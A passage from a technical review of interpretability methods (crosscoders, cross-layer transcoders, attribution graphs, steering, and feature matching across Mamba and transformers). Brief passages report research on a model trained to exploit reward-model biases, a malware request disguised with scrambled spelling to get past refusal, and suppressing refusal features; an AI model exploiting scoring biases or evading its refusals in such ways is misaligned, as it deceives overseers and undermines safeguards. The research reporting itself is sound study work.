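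Both measures run from 1 (a single layer) to 8 (all layers equally). Suppose a feature writes vectors of equal length to all eight layers, but its strength falls by 80% if either layer 3 or layer 4 is removed and doesn't change if any other layer is removed. Its norm coherence is 8, and its functional coherence is (0.8 + 0.8)/0.8 = 2. Demou and colleagues found similar values in ordinary crosscoders, whose features averaged over 7 for norm coherence and about 2 for functional coherence.

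They see this as a failure to learn genuine cross-layer features. But the residual stream is similar from one layer to the next, so an encoder can detect a persistent concept well from one or two layers and gain little by reading the rest. Low functional coherence shows which layers the crosscoder uses, but the network may still represent the concept at all eight.

The fmxcoder changes the crosscoder in two ways. An ordinary crosscoder learns the weights for each layer independently, whereas an fmxcoder builds each encoder weight from three matrices:

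$$E_{j,i,l} = \text{Tr}(A_j\,B_i\,C_l)$$

Here the matrix $A_j$ belongs to dimension $j$ of the activation, $B_i$ to feature $i$ and $C_l$ to layer $l$, and the trace (Tr) sums the diagonal of their product. The decoder has the same form. All features share the layer matrices, so relationships between layers encoded in them during training can benefit the whole dictionary. The team chose the matrix sizes to match the parameter count of an ordinary crosscoder.

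The other change is to mask layers at random during training. Each layer's activation has a 5% chance of being replaced with zeros in the encoder's input, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct that layer. A feature that depends on one layer fails whenever that layer is masked, so training favours features that read from several layers.

For Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Average F1 score |
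|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 1.58 | 64.8 |
| Ordinary crosscoder | 3.29 | 51.2 |
| Fmxcoder without masking | 2.03 | 81.9 |
| Fmxcoder with masking | 2.07 | 73.0 |

The F1 score measures how accurately features identify the class of a text in six tasks, such as recognising the topic of a news story. A perfect score is 100. The ordinary crosscoder did worse than the SAEs, although Lindsey's did better for its size. The ordinary crosscoder may have scored lower because it could use only 64 active features to describe eight layers, while each SAE could use 64 for one layer.

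Factorisation clearly helps, but the benefit of reading from more layers is less certain. In Pythia-410M, factorisation alone raised the F1 score from 47 to 74, while functional coherence stayed near 2. Adding masking, which trains for coherence, doubled it but lowered the F1 score to 68.

The strongest evidence for the masked version comes from GPT-4o-mini, which classified each feature as representing a meaning or only a surface pattern, such as digits or closing brackets. In Gemma, it classified 3,319 features as meaningful in the masked fmxcoder and 405 in the ordinary crosscoder. The comparison did not include the unmasked fmxcoder, so it is unclear whether masking or factorisation caused the difference. The team trained each model only once and warns that such judges are not always reliable.

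### Cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) describes what the MLP layers compute, where an ordinary crosscoder describes the activations that result. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They wanted the features as building blocks for attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features lead to a particular output. If $\mathbf{x}^l$ is the residual stream before the MLP at layer $l$ and $\mathbf{y}^l$ is that MLP's output, a CLT computes

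$$\mathbf{f}^l = \text{JumpReLU}(W_e^l\,\mathbf{x}^l), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^l = \sum_{k\le l} W_d^{k\to l}\,\mathbf{f}^k$$

The prediction for layer 6, for example, adds up contributions from features that read at layers 1 to 6. A single sarcasm feature that reads at layer 5 can supply the 0.6 that layer 5 writes and the 0.4 that layer 6 writes. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l\|\mathbf{y}^l-\hat{\mathbf{y}}^l\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_l\sum_i\tanh\big(c\,\|\mathbf{w}_i^l\|_2\,f_i^l\big)$$

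where $\mathbf{w}_i^l$ now joins all the directions that feature $i$ of layer $l$ writes, and $c$ is a constant. This is the joint length, which makes spreading cheap, and the tanh levels off for strong features, which makes it cheaper still.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features across all layers, with 88 active per token. By the team's measure, it left about 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, but left 21.7% unexplained. Larger models again seem harder to describe, though the two CLTs also differed in their training data.

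Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders, which have a separate dictionary for each MLP layer. With the same total number of features, CLTs did better on reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability scores. With the same training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others.

Other groups have found much the same in small language models. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, 2025), which collects results from five organisations, reports that CLTs generally gave more complete attribution graphs for GPT-2 than per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters. The advantage may not extend to every network. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that the two designs behaved very similarly when they replaced the MLP layers of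 an image model.

### The number of decoders

The main obstacle to larger CLTs is memory. Features that read at the first of $L$ layers need $L$ decoder matrices, those at the second need $L-1$, and so on, for a total of $L(L+1)/2$. A model with 36 layers, such as Qwen3-8B, needs 666 decoder matrices, compared with 36 for per-layer transcoders. With 32,768 features per layer and a residual stream of width 4,096, the CLT has

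$$(666+36)\times 32{,}768\times 4{,}096 \approx 94\text{ billion}$$

parameters, including the 36 encoders, which is more than ten times as many as the model has. Per-layer transcoders of the same width would have about 9.7 billion.

Compute is a smaller problem, because only a few features are active on each token and a program can skip the decoder weights of the rest. McDougall and colleagues did this in Gemma Scope 2, which made compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers, so the team had to split the decoders across many chips.

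Released CLTs are therefore mostly for small models. Gemma Scope 2 covers five model sizes but has CLTs only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. It has weakly causal crosscoders for all five sizes, but these cover only four layers, spaced from 25% to 85% of the way through the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used CLTs that another researcher had trained for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

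McDougall and colleagues also saved compute by starting these models from single-layer dictionaries they had already trained. Because joining the dictionaries directly gave many copies of the same concept, they worked upwards from the earliest layer and, each time they selected a feature, excluded its closest match in the later layers. Finding these matches is the same problem as in the previous section, but a wrong match does less harm here because training continues afterwards.

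Training a CLT for a small model now takes a modest amount of computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. A CLT with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, trained on three times as much text, would take about 3,800 hours. The open-source library *CLT-Forge* (2026) trained 65,536 features per layer for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Its CLTs for that model and GPT-2 explained roughly 70% to 80% of the variance. Storage can be a bigger burden. Saving the activations of all layers of the Llama model for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes, according to *The Circuits Research Landscape*.

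### Letting the model divide its features between layers

A CLT also needs a rule for how many features can be active at each layer. The simplest rule gives every layer the same number, but some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, worked mainly at ByteDance and trained a CLT that divides the features itself. For each token, it gives every feature in every layer the score

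$$s_i^l = f_i^l\,\|\mathbf{w}_i^l\|_2$$

which is the feature's strength times the joint length of its decoder directions. It then keeps the 360 highest-scoring features in the whole model, wherever they are. The team compared this with a version that keeps exactly 10 in each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
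| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |

The improvement over ordinary TopK was only about half a percentage point. It was larger in layers 15 to 19, the hardest layers, where the unexplained share fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points from over 40%. The improvement over JumpReLU was much larger, but this may be partly because JumpReLU is hard to tune. In the GPT-2 experiments that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath collected, JumpReLU gave the best CLTs, though it took more tuning than TopK.

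Zhuo and colleagues also tried choosing the strongest features over a whole batch of tokens. This gave a slightly lower error of 26.98% during training, but running the CLT on single inputs requires fixed thresholds, which raised the error to 29.04%. Cross-Layer TopK avoids this problem because it chooses features for each token separately. Its fixed total also makes it easier to skip inactive features, and on 128 chips the team's implementation made each training step 2.9 times as fast.

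The model gave most layers from 10 to 22 between 12 and 14 active features each, with a peak of 14.4 at layer 16, but gave the final layer only 0.9. From layer 5 to layer 27, the allocation had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard each layer was to reconstruct with 10 features. Early layers got more features than their difficulty would suggest. Layer 3, for instance, got 13.8 although it was easy to reconstruct. The last nine layers lost features and became up to 2.2 points less accurate.

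Larger dictionaries reduced the error slowly. The unexplained share was proportional to the number of features per layer raised to the power −0.16, so halving it would take about 76 times as many features. The exponent is close to the one Gao and colleagues found for SAEs with 32 active features on GPT-4, ignoring the floor in their formula. But Zhuo and colleagues tested only a fourfold range of sizes, because larger CLTs would have taken too much compute.

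### Work assigned to the wrong layer

Because CLT features can write to later layers, one feature can represent a concept split across layers, but the CLT can also misrepresent the computation. Training rewards a feature for predicting a later layer's output, regardless of why the prediction works. Suppose layer 3 detects legal language and layer 9 detects formal language, using different evidence. If legal texts in the training data are nearly always formal, a feature that reads at layer 3 can learn to write both layers' outputs. The CLT then shows a link from layer 3 to the output of layer 9, although the two are only correlated. The prediction would fail on a casual conversation about law.

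A CLT may also skip a separate step that a later layer computes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a tiny hand-built network with four binary inputs and two MLP layers. The first layer computes whether inputs 1 and 2 differ and whether inputs 3 and 4 differ, and the second computes whether both answers are yes. A CLT reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. Per-layer transcoders, which reconstruct each layer's output using only that layer's features, recovered both steps.

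The joint penalty causes this because, once a feature is active, writing to another layer adds little to the penalty, while activating a new feature at that layer adds much more. A TopK rule limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't penalize additional decoder directions.

A lookup table is easy to learn for a network with only 16 possible inputs. Language models have far too many inputs for this to work in general, but the researchers found signs of the problem in real models. In their CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer.

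They also studied how Gemma 2 2B completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". Judging by the CLT, the model had simply memorised the text. Per-layer transcoders revealed more general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The features therefore seem to influence the prediction in a way that the CLT misses, although nobody knows the model's true computation.

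Other CLTs concentrate their features less heavily in the early layers. *The Circuits Research Landscape* describes CLTs in which the number of active features generally rose with depth, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. In Qwen3, most of the allocation of features follows difficulty. But Zhuo and colleagues attribute the surplus in the early layers to how easily features there can write to later layers, and say that earlier features partly reconstruct the outputs of the last layers. The objection predicts this pattern at both ends of the network.

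Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged that even a CLT with no reconstruction error might use different mechanisms from the model's. In their example, the prompt is "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", and per-layer transcoders show a chain in which Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforce each other. The CLT collapses the repeated Copenhagen features into features at layer 1 and doesn't show the mutual reinforcement. Its account is therefore unfaithful if the model really works the way the per-layer transcoders show.

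Ameisen and colleagues reply that collapsing such chains is often useful. The residual stream tends to grow with depth, so later layers must keep amplifying a feature to stop newer information from drowning it out. Per-layer transcoders show each amplification as a separate step, and if they miss one of the features, researchers can't trace the chain further back. Ameisen and colleagues also hope that varied training text and the requirement to reconstruct every layer's output will discourage false shortcuts.

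The results were checked by changing features and comparing the effects in the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with those in the original model. In these tests, per-layer transcoders were about as faithful as CLTs, though in the largest dictionaries the per-layer transcoders' errors accumulated slightly faster over several layers. So there is no sign that CLTs are less faithful overall. But the tests average over many interventions, so a CLT could pass them and skip an important step in a particular case.

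The direct test is the one described earlier for cross-layer superposition, which blocks what an earlier layer passes to a later one. If the later layer still makes its contribution, a single CLT feature is a fair description. If it doesn't, the later layer may only be amplifying the same concept, which a CLT can reasonably merge into one feature. It may also be turning one concept into another, such as Copenhagen into Denmark, in which case the CLT should have two features. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath list as an open question what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the underlying model.

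## Causal tests that replace parts of the network with features

Researchers test transfer of function in two main ways. In replacement tests, they replace the network's own activity with a dictionary's reconstructions. In interventions, they turn particular features up or down and check whether later features and the output respond as predicted.

### How errors compound

Most of the replacement tests described so far changed one layer. Replacing every MLP layer at once is much harder, because each dictionary receives activations that earlier replacements have distorted. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* distinguishes reconstruction (how closely each layer's output matches the original) from replacement (how closely the whole model's predictions match). A set of dictionaries can do well on reconstruction and still do badly on replacement.

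For example, suppose four layers pass a concept along, and each turns the strength $x$ that it receives into $2\times\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$. An input of 1 gives an output of 1, so the concept goes through unchanged. Now suppose that each layer's replacement gives an output 10% too low:

| Layer | Original network | Only this layer replaced | All four layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
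| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Each replacement looks good when tested alone. When they are all used together, the concept is lost because layer 4 receives it at a strength of 0.40, below that layer's threshold. Errors may grow more slowly in a real transformer, where some of them cancel out. But the dictionaries were trained only on activations from the intact network, not on the distorted ones that the replacements produce.

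Ameisen's team ran this test with their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, leaving attention running as usual and taking every MLP output from the CLT. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. A small error rate per layer is enough to produce this result. If replacing each of the model's 17 MLP layers independently had a 4% chance of changing the top prediction, agreement would be $0.96^{17}$, or 50%.

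Image models show a similar pattern. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* reports that a vision transformer stayed close to its original accuracy when transcoders replaced only late layers, but did worse when they replaced all layers for every part of the image. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes replacing all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1. The compounding errors changed textures, small objects and sharp edges, but the pictures kept their composition, object placement and style.

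### Putting the errors back

Because a replacement model that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to how the original works, researchers usually correct it for the prompt they are studying. They run the original network, record the difference between each MLP's real output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as a fixed vector, called an error term. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The result, called a local replacement model, behaves identically to the original, but only on that prompt (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

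This agreement holds by construction, so it is not evidence for the features. The two models would agree even if the dictionary had no features, because the error terms would account for everything. Evidence has to come from how much of the computation the features account for, and from whether the local model still behaves like the original after a change.

Agreement rates therefore mean little unless we know whether the error terms were included and how predictable the prompts were. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, using 50 prompts for each stage of the process it studied. This rate can't be compared directly with the CLT's 50%, which was measured on tokens chosen to be uncertain.

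### Circuits made of features

A circuit is a part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. Earlier circuits consisted of attention heads and neurons, which are often polysemantic. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits out of SAE features instead. They scored each circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value and measuring how much of the behaviour survived:

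$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $m$ measures the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject, and "nothing" means the model with every unit set to its average value. If $m$ is 5 for the full model, 1 for the averaged model and 3 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.5.

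The circuits that the team interpreted were small, and Shi and colleagues point out that these circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21. In the example, a circuit with that faithfulness would have a preference of 1.84, much closer to the averaged model's preference than to the full model's. A larger circuit can preserve more of a behaviour, but a person then has more to understand.

An incomplete set of features can still be useful. In a method called SHIFT, a person looks at the features that influence a classifier and removes those that seem irrelevant to its task. Marks and colleagues found that this improved the classifier's performance on new kinds of data. This is good causal evidence, because the person chose the features by their apparent meaning and removing them had the intended effect. The team also discovered thousands of circuits automatically, but finding a circuit this way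 is much easier than checking what it does.

SAE features are awkward for circuits that pass through an MLP. The neurons between one SAE and the next are nonlinear, so a feature's effect on a later feature changes with whatever else is active, and a connection measured on one prompt may not hold on another. Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this by replacing the MLP with a transcoder. Leaving attention aside, the direct contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is then

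$$f_s \times (\mathbf{w}_{\text{dec},s}\cdot\mathbf{w}_{\text{enc},t})$$

The strength $f_s$ depends on the input, but the term in brackets is the same for every input, so researchers can read it from the weights. In models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs. The team used them to study how GPT-2 small completes a range of years with an end year that comes after the start year.

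Fixed weights can mislead, however, because millions of features share one residual stream and nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that never fire together. Ameisen's team found that many of the largest weights in the 18-layer model connected features with no clear relation. Weighting the connections by how often both features fire made them easier to interpret, but it can hide cases where one feature prevents another from firing.

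### Two-step recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku

An attribution graph shows how features contribute to a model's output on a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each edge is the direct contribution of one node to another, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Because a graph can have millions of edges, researchers remove the less influential nodes and edges. With Ameisen's usual settings, the smaller graph keeps about a tenth of the nodes and accounts for about 20% less of the behaviour.

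Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the 30-million-feature CLT. In one case, the prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a link between the two cities, or it could work out the state first. The main steps in the graph are:

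1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital.
3. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that promote "Austin".
4. Those features raise the score of "Austin" as the next token.

The graph also has a direct path from the Dallas features to the Austin features, so it contains both two-step reasoning and something like memorisation.

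The team then tested these steps in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-naming ones, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the capital-naming features but not the Texas ones. When the researchers suppressed the capital-naming features directly, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

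In another test, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Haiku then output "Sacramento". This is the most convincing of the tests, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain the result. But it doesn't show how much that link normally contributes, since a strong enough California signal could override it. Some swaps with places that are not US states needed stronger signals.

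The same circuit seems to exist in other models. *ADAG* (2026) notes that separate research on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct found that the model follows very similar steps, first retrieving the state and then its capital. The circuit is therefore less likely to be an artefact of one CLT.

The circuits that Lindsey and colleagues published are good evidence that features can reveal real computation in a commercial model, but weak evidence that they usually do, because the team chose cases where the method had worked. The team estimates that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

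### How well the graphs match the network

Ameisen's team used a replacement score to measure how much of the influence on an output traces back to the prompt through features. Suppose an output gets 60% of its input from one feature and 40% from error terms, and the feature gets half of its own input from the prompt and half from error terms. The replacement score is then $0.6\times0.5$, or 30%. The completeness score instead gives partial credit for each step that features explain.

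They give both scores for the 18-layer model on a prompt that ends "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone":

| Dictionary | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

In the cross-layer transcoder's graph, 39% of the influence did not trace back to the prompt through features, compared with 63% in the per-layer transcoders' graph. The two graphs have nearly equal completeness scores, which suggests that much of this gap comes from the longer chains in the per-layer graph, where an error term can enter at each step.

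These figures are for one prompt, and others can be much worse. In one case, Haiku refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This failure matters because unusual inputs are often the ones people most want to understand.

To check the connections between features, the team removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The graphs therefore predict fairly well which features affect which others.

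Local replacement models are less good at predicting exactly what will change. One layer after a change, the predicted and real effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 0.4 of the size of the real effect. A prediction of the right size that pointed 37 degrees away from the real effect would give both figures. The predictions got considerably worse over further layers, just as replacement seems to work better for single steps than for long chains. The predicted size of the effects went wrong faster than their direction, and the team suspects that fixing the normalisation factors causes much of the error in size.

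An arithmetic example shows this mixture of success and failure. For "36+59=", Haiku's graph has one path that finds the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. This fits the graph, because the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91.

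Some successful interventions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that, in a graph, feature A activates B, which activates C. When researchers suppress A, they hold the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer at values computed in advance, and leave the attention patterns fixed. B then drops almost automatically because of the weights that produced the edge from A to B. Checking whether C and the output change too is more informative. Lindsey's team usually tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect, which also makes success more likely. The team regards changes in the model's actual output as the best evidence.

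### The gap left by attention

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs can show what information moved between tokens but not why. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the step in which the model attends to that token because it also followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature on option B, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

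One response is to decompose the output of attention. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) reports interpretable SAE features in the attention outputs of models with up to 2 billion parameters, including features for nearby context, distant context and repeated sequences. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) combined such SAEs with transcoders in GPT-2 small to make the paths through attention values and MLPs linear, and traced circuits for closing brackets and for repeated text. Both methods help explain what an attention head outputs, but explaining which tokens it attends to requires decomposing the attention score.

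Each attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it could look at. The score for looking from token $t$ to token $s$ is the product of the two. If features with directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ describe the activations at both tokens, the score is roughly

$$\text{score}(t,s) \approx \sum_{i,j} f_i(t)\,f_j(s)\;\mathbf{d}_i^\top M\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

where the matrix $M$ combines the head's query and key weights. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at each token, and is positive if the pair attracts attention and negative if it repels it. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 pairs for a single head and a single pair of tokens. Several heads may also share one job, so the pairs for one head can give a misleading picture.

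*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) used interactions of this kind to explain attention patterns and added them to attribution graphs. A later experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), tested the idea on 129 questions with two possible answers. Haiku answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 questions). The researchers found that harm features on the key side and refusal features on the query side together reduced attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93% (120 questions).

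The model evidently still had the information it needed to answer. But the recovery alone doesn't prove the explanation, because suppressing refusal could restore the answers through a mechanism other than attention. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

Attention heads are also hard to characterise from one task, because an account that is correct on one prompt may describe the head poorly on other text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Haiku across a wide range of text and found that a head's general behaviour rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. For instance, the mechanism that selects answers to multiple-choice questions also operates on much broader kinds of text.

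A more ambitious approach replaces attention as well as the MLPs. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes two dictionaries, one for queries and one for keys, that train together to reproduce a layer's attention patterns, but not necessarily the exact queries and keys. In November 2026, nuppal's *Tracing Feature Circuits* set out a design that extends this to the whole of GPT-2. Each layer has separate transcoders for queries and keys, for the values that attention moves, and for the MLP. The query and key transcoders use about 10 to 20 active features per token, with more in later layers.

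If this design works well, a feature circuit could include the reasons for attending to a token, and researchers would no longer need to hold the attention patterns fixed. But errors could arise in more places. A wrong attention pattern can also cause a larger error than a slightly wrong MLP output, because it brings in information from the wrong token.

### Steering with a single feature

Steering means adding a feature's direction to the network's activity, or strengthening or suppressing the feature, and observing the output. Templeton and colleagues found that steering features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including ones for deception, sycophancy and bias, changed behaviour in ways that matched the features' descriptions. This shows that the directions can influence the model's output, which can't be established just by describing what makes the features fire. But the team says it lacks rigorous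 ways to tell whether its features faithfully capture the model's computation.

These tests call for caution because a feature's direction can work without being exactly right. Suppose the network represents a concept along **d**, and a feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it. Adding the feature at strength 10 adds 6 along **d**, which may be far more than the network ever produces on its own. The output changes as expected, even though the added vector has a larger component, 8, perpendicular to **d**.

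To change Haiku's output, researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero did too little. In the 18-layer model, reversing a feature that helps choose the second letter of an acronym had only a minor effect, and the output changed noticeably only at five times that strength. Ameisen's team suspects that such features capture only part of the mechanism. Interventions this strong can also push the network into states that it never reaches on ordinary text.

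Even a successful intervention may not identify the main cause of an answer. Lindsey's team studied a model that Anthropic had trained to satisfy biases in the systems that score answers during training, including a bias toward chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate". Suppressing the features for the scoring biases changed the answer to vegetables. In the attribution graph, however, those features contributed only weakly to the original answer, and most of the support for chocolate came from features that are active in recipes generally.

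An intervention with no visible effect is also hard to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If a behavior similarly depends on many features, removing one may not visibly change the output, even though that feature normally contributes to it.

Steering is more informative when it tests a specific prediction. Before Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible last words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", were active on the line break. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the last word when the researchers did it at the line break, but had no effect at other tokens. If the added direction simply pushed the model towards saying "green", it should also have worked closer to the end of the line. The researchers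 found such features in about half of the poems they examined, so either the model does not always plan its rhymes or the CLT lacks features for some of the words.

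## Recurrent, hybrid and mixture-of-experts language models

In the transformers discussed so far, nearly every layer combines attention with an MLP that processes every token. Many newer language models replace one or both of these parts but keep the residual stream, so researchers can train ordinary SAEs on them. It is less clear whether the features correspond to those in a transformer, and whether SAEs work on the parts that a standard transformer doesn't have.

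### What replaces attention and the MLP

Attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so a transformer's memory grows with the text. A recurrent model instead has a memory of fixed size, its state, which it updates at each token. Mamba, the best-known state-space model, does this in two steps. A short convolution first mixes the current token with the three before it. The layer then updates its state:

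$$\mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{a}_t\circ\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_t$$

Here $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and both $\mathbf{a}_t$ (how much to keep) and $\mathbf{b}_t$ (what to add) depend on the convolution's output. A Mamba layer also takes the place of an MLP, so a Mamba model has about twice as many layers as a transformer of similar size. RWKV is another family of recurrent models. Gated DeltaNet is a type of recurrent layer whose state is a matrix, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models are hybrids that combine these layers with ordinary attention.

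Mixture-of-experts models instead replace the MLP in each layer with many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 per token. This gives the model many more parameters without a matching increase in compute.

### Matching features between Mamba and a transformer

The most careful comparison of architectures is by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*. They studied Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, and Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers. Both have a residual stream of width 768, use the same tokenizer and learned from the Pile. The team trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of both models, then ran them on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature, at any layer, whose activity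 correlated with it most closely:

$$\rho_i = \max_j\,\text{corr}(f_i,\,g_j)$$

where $f_i$ and $g_j$ are the strengths of Pythia feature $i$ and Mamba feature $j$ over all the tokens.

The average was 0.74, which is hard to judge by itself. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the matching with two easier comparisons:

| Pythia features compared with | What differs | Average best-match correlation |
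|---|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | SAE seed | 0.81 |
| SAEs on another Pythia-160M | Model seed and SAE training | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba-130M | Architecture as well | 0.74 |

The seed comparisons make the design strong because they show how much of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect 1 would exist without Mamba. Two SAEs trained on the same network reach only 0.81, which accounts for most of the gap. Using a transformer with a different seed lowers the average by 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only another 0.02. For more than 60% of Pythia features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the second Pythia model.

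Neurons, in contrast, showed almost no similarity between the two architectures. The results for RWKV-169M were similar to those for Mamba, but with slightly lower correlations.

Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates to match, which could have raised its score. But when the team matched in the other direction, Mamba's features had half as many candidates and scored slightly higher. They attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple features, which match best.

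Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth in the two models. For instance, a feature from layer 4 of Pythia usually had its best match around layer 8 of Mamba. The early layers were a slight exception, since the first seven layers of Mamba mostly matched the first three of Pythia.

More than 30% of Pythia features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, but these were typically features for single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Features that GPT-4o rated as more complex had lower correlations, and features with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. The complex features' correlations were lower partly because correlation depends on how strongly a feature fires as well as where. For example, if two features fire on the same two tokens out of a million, one with strengths 4 and 1 and the other with strengths 1 and 4, their correlation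 is only about 8/17, or 0.47, even though they might represent the same concept.

The average score is weaker evidence that the models work alike because many of the features are simple. Any language model has to represent the current token, so two models can have matching features for commas even if they process language differently. The seed comparisons show how high the score could reasonably be, but measuring how much agreement comes from the text alone would require a comparison with untrained networks.

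Wang and colleagues also looked for a circuit shared by transformers and Mamba. Given text of the form "A B … A", language models tend to predict B, a behaviour known as induction. In a transformer, one attention head records at B which token came before it, and another finds B by looking for a token that followed A. To find the equivalent in Mamba, they replaced parts of its activity with the corresponding parts from a text containing a different B. Replacing the state at layer 17 lowered the logit for B by 8 to 10, far more than at any other layer.

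Mamba also stores B together with A and later retrieves it, but it writes the pair into its state at the token after B. The convolution makes this possible because its window still includes both A and B. Mamba could have written the pair at B itself, and the team doesn't know why the write happens one token later. They ran these tests on the network's own activity rather than on SAE features, so the results support universality but don't show that the SAEs capture the circuit.

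### A reported match of 99.98%

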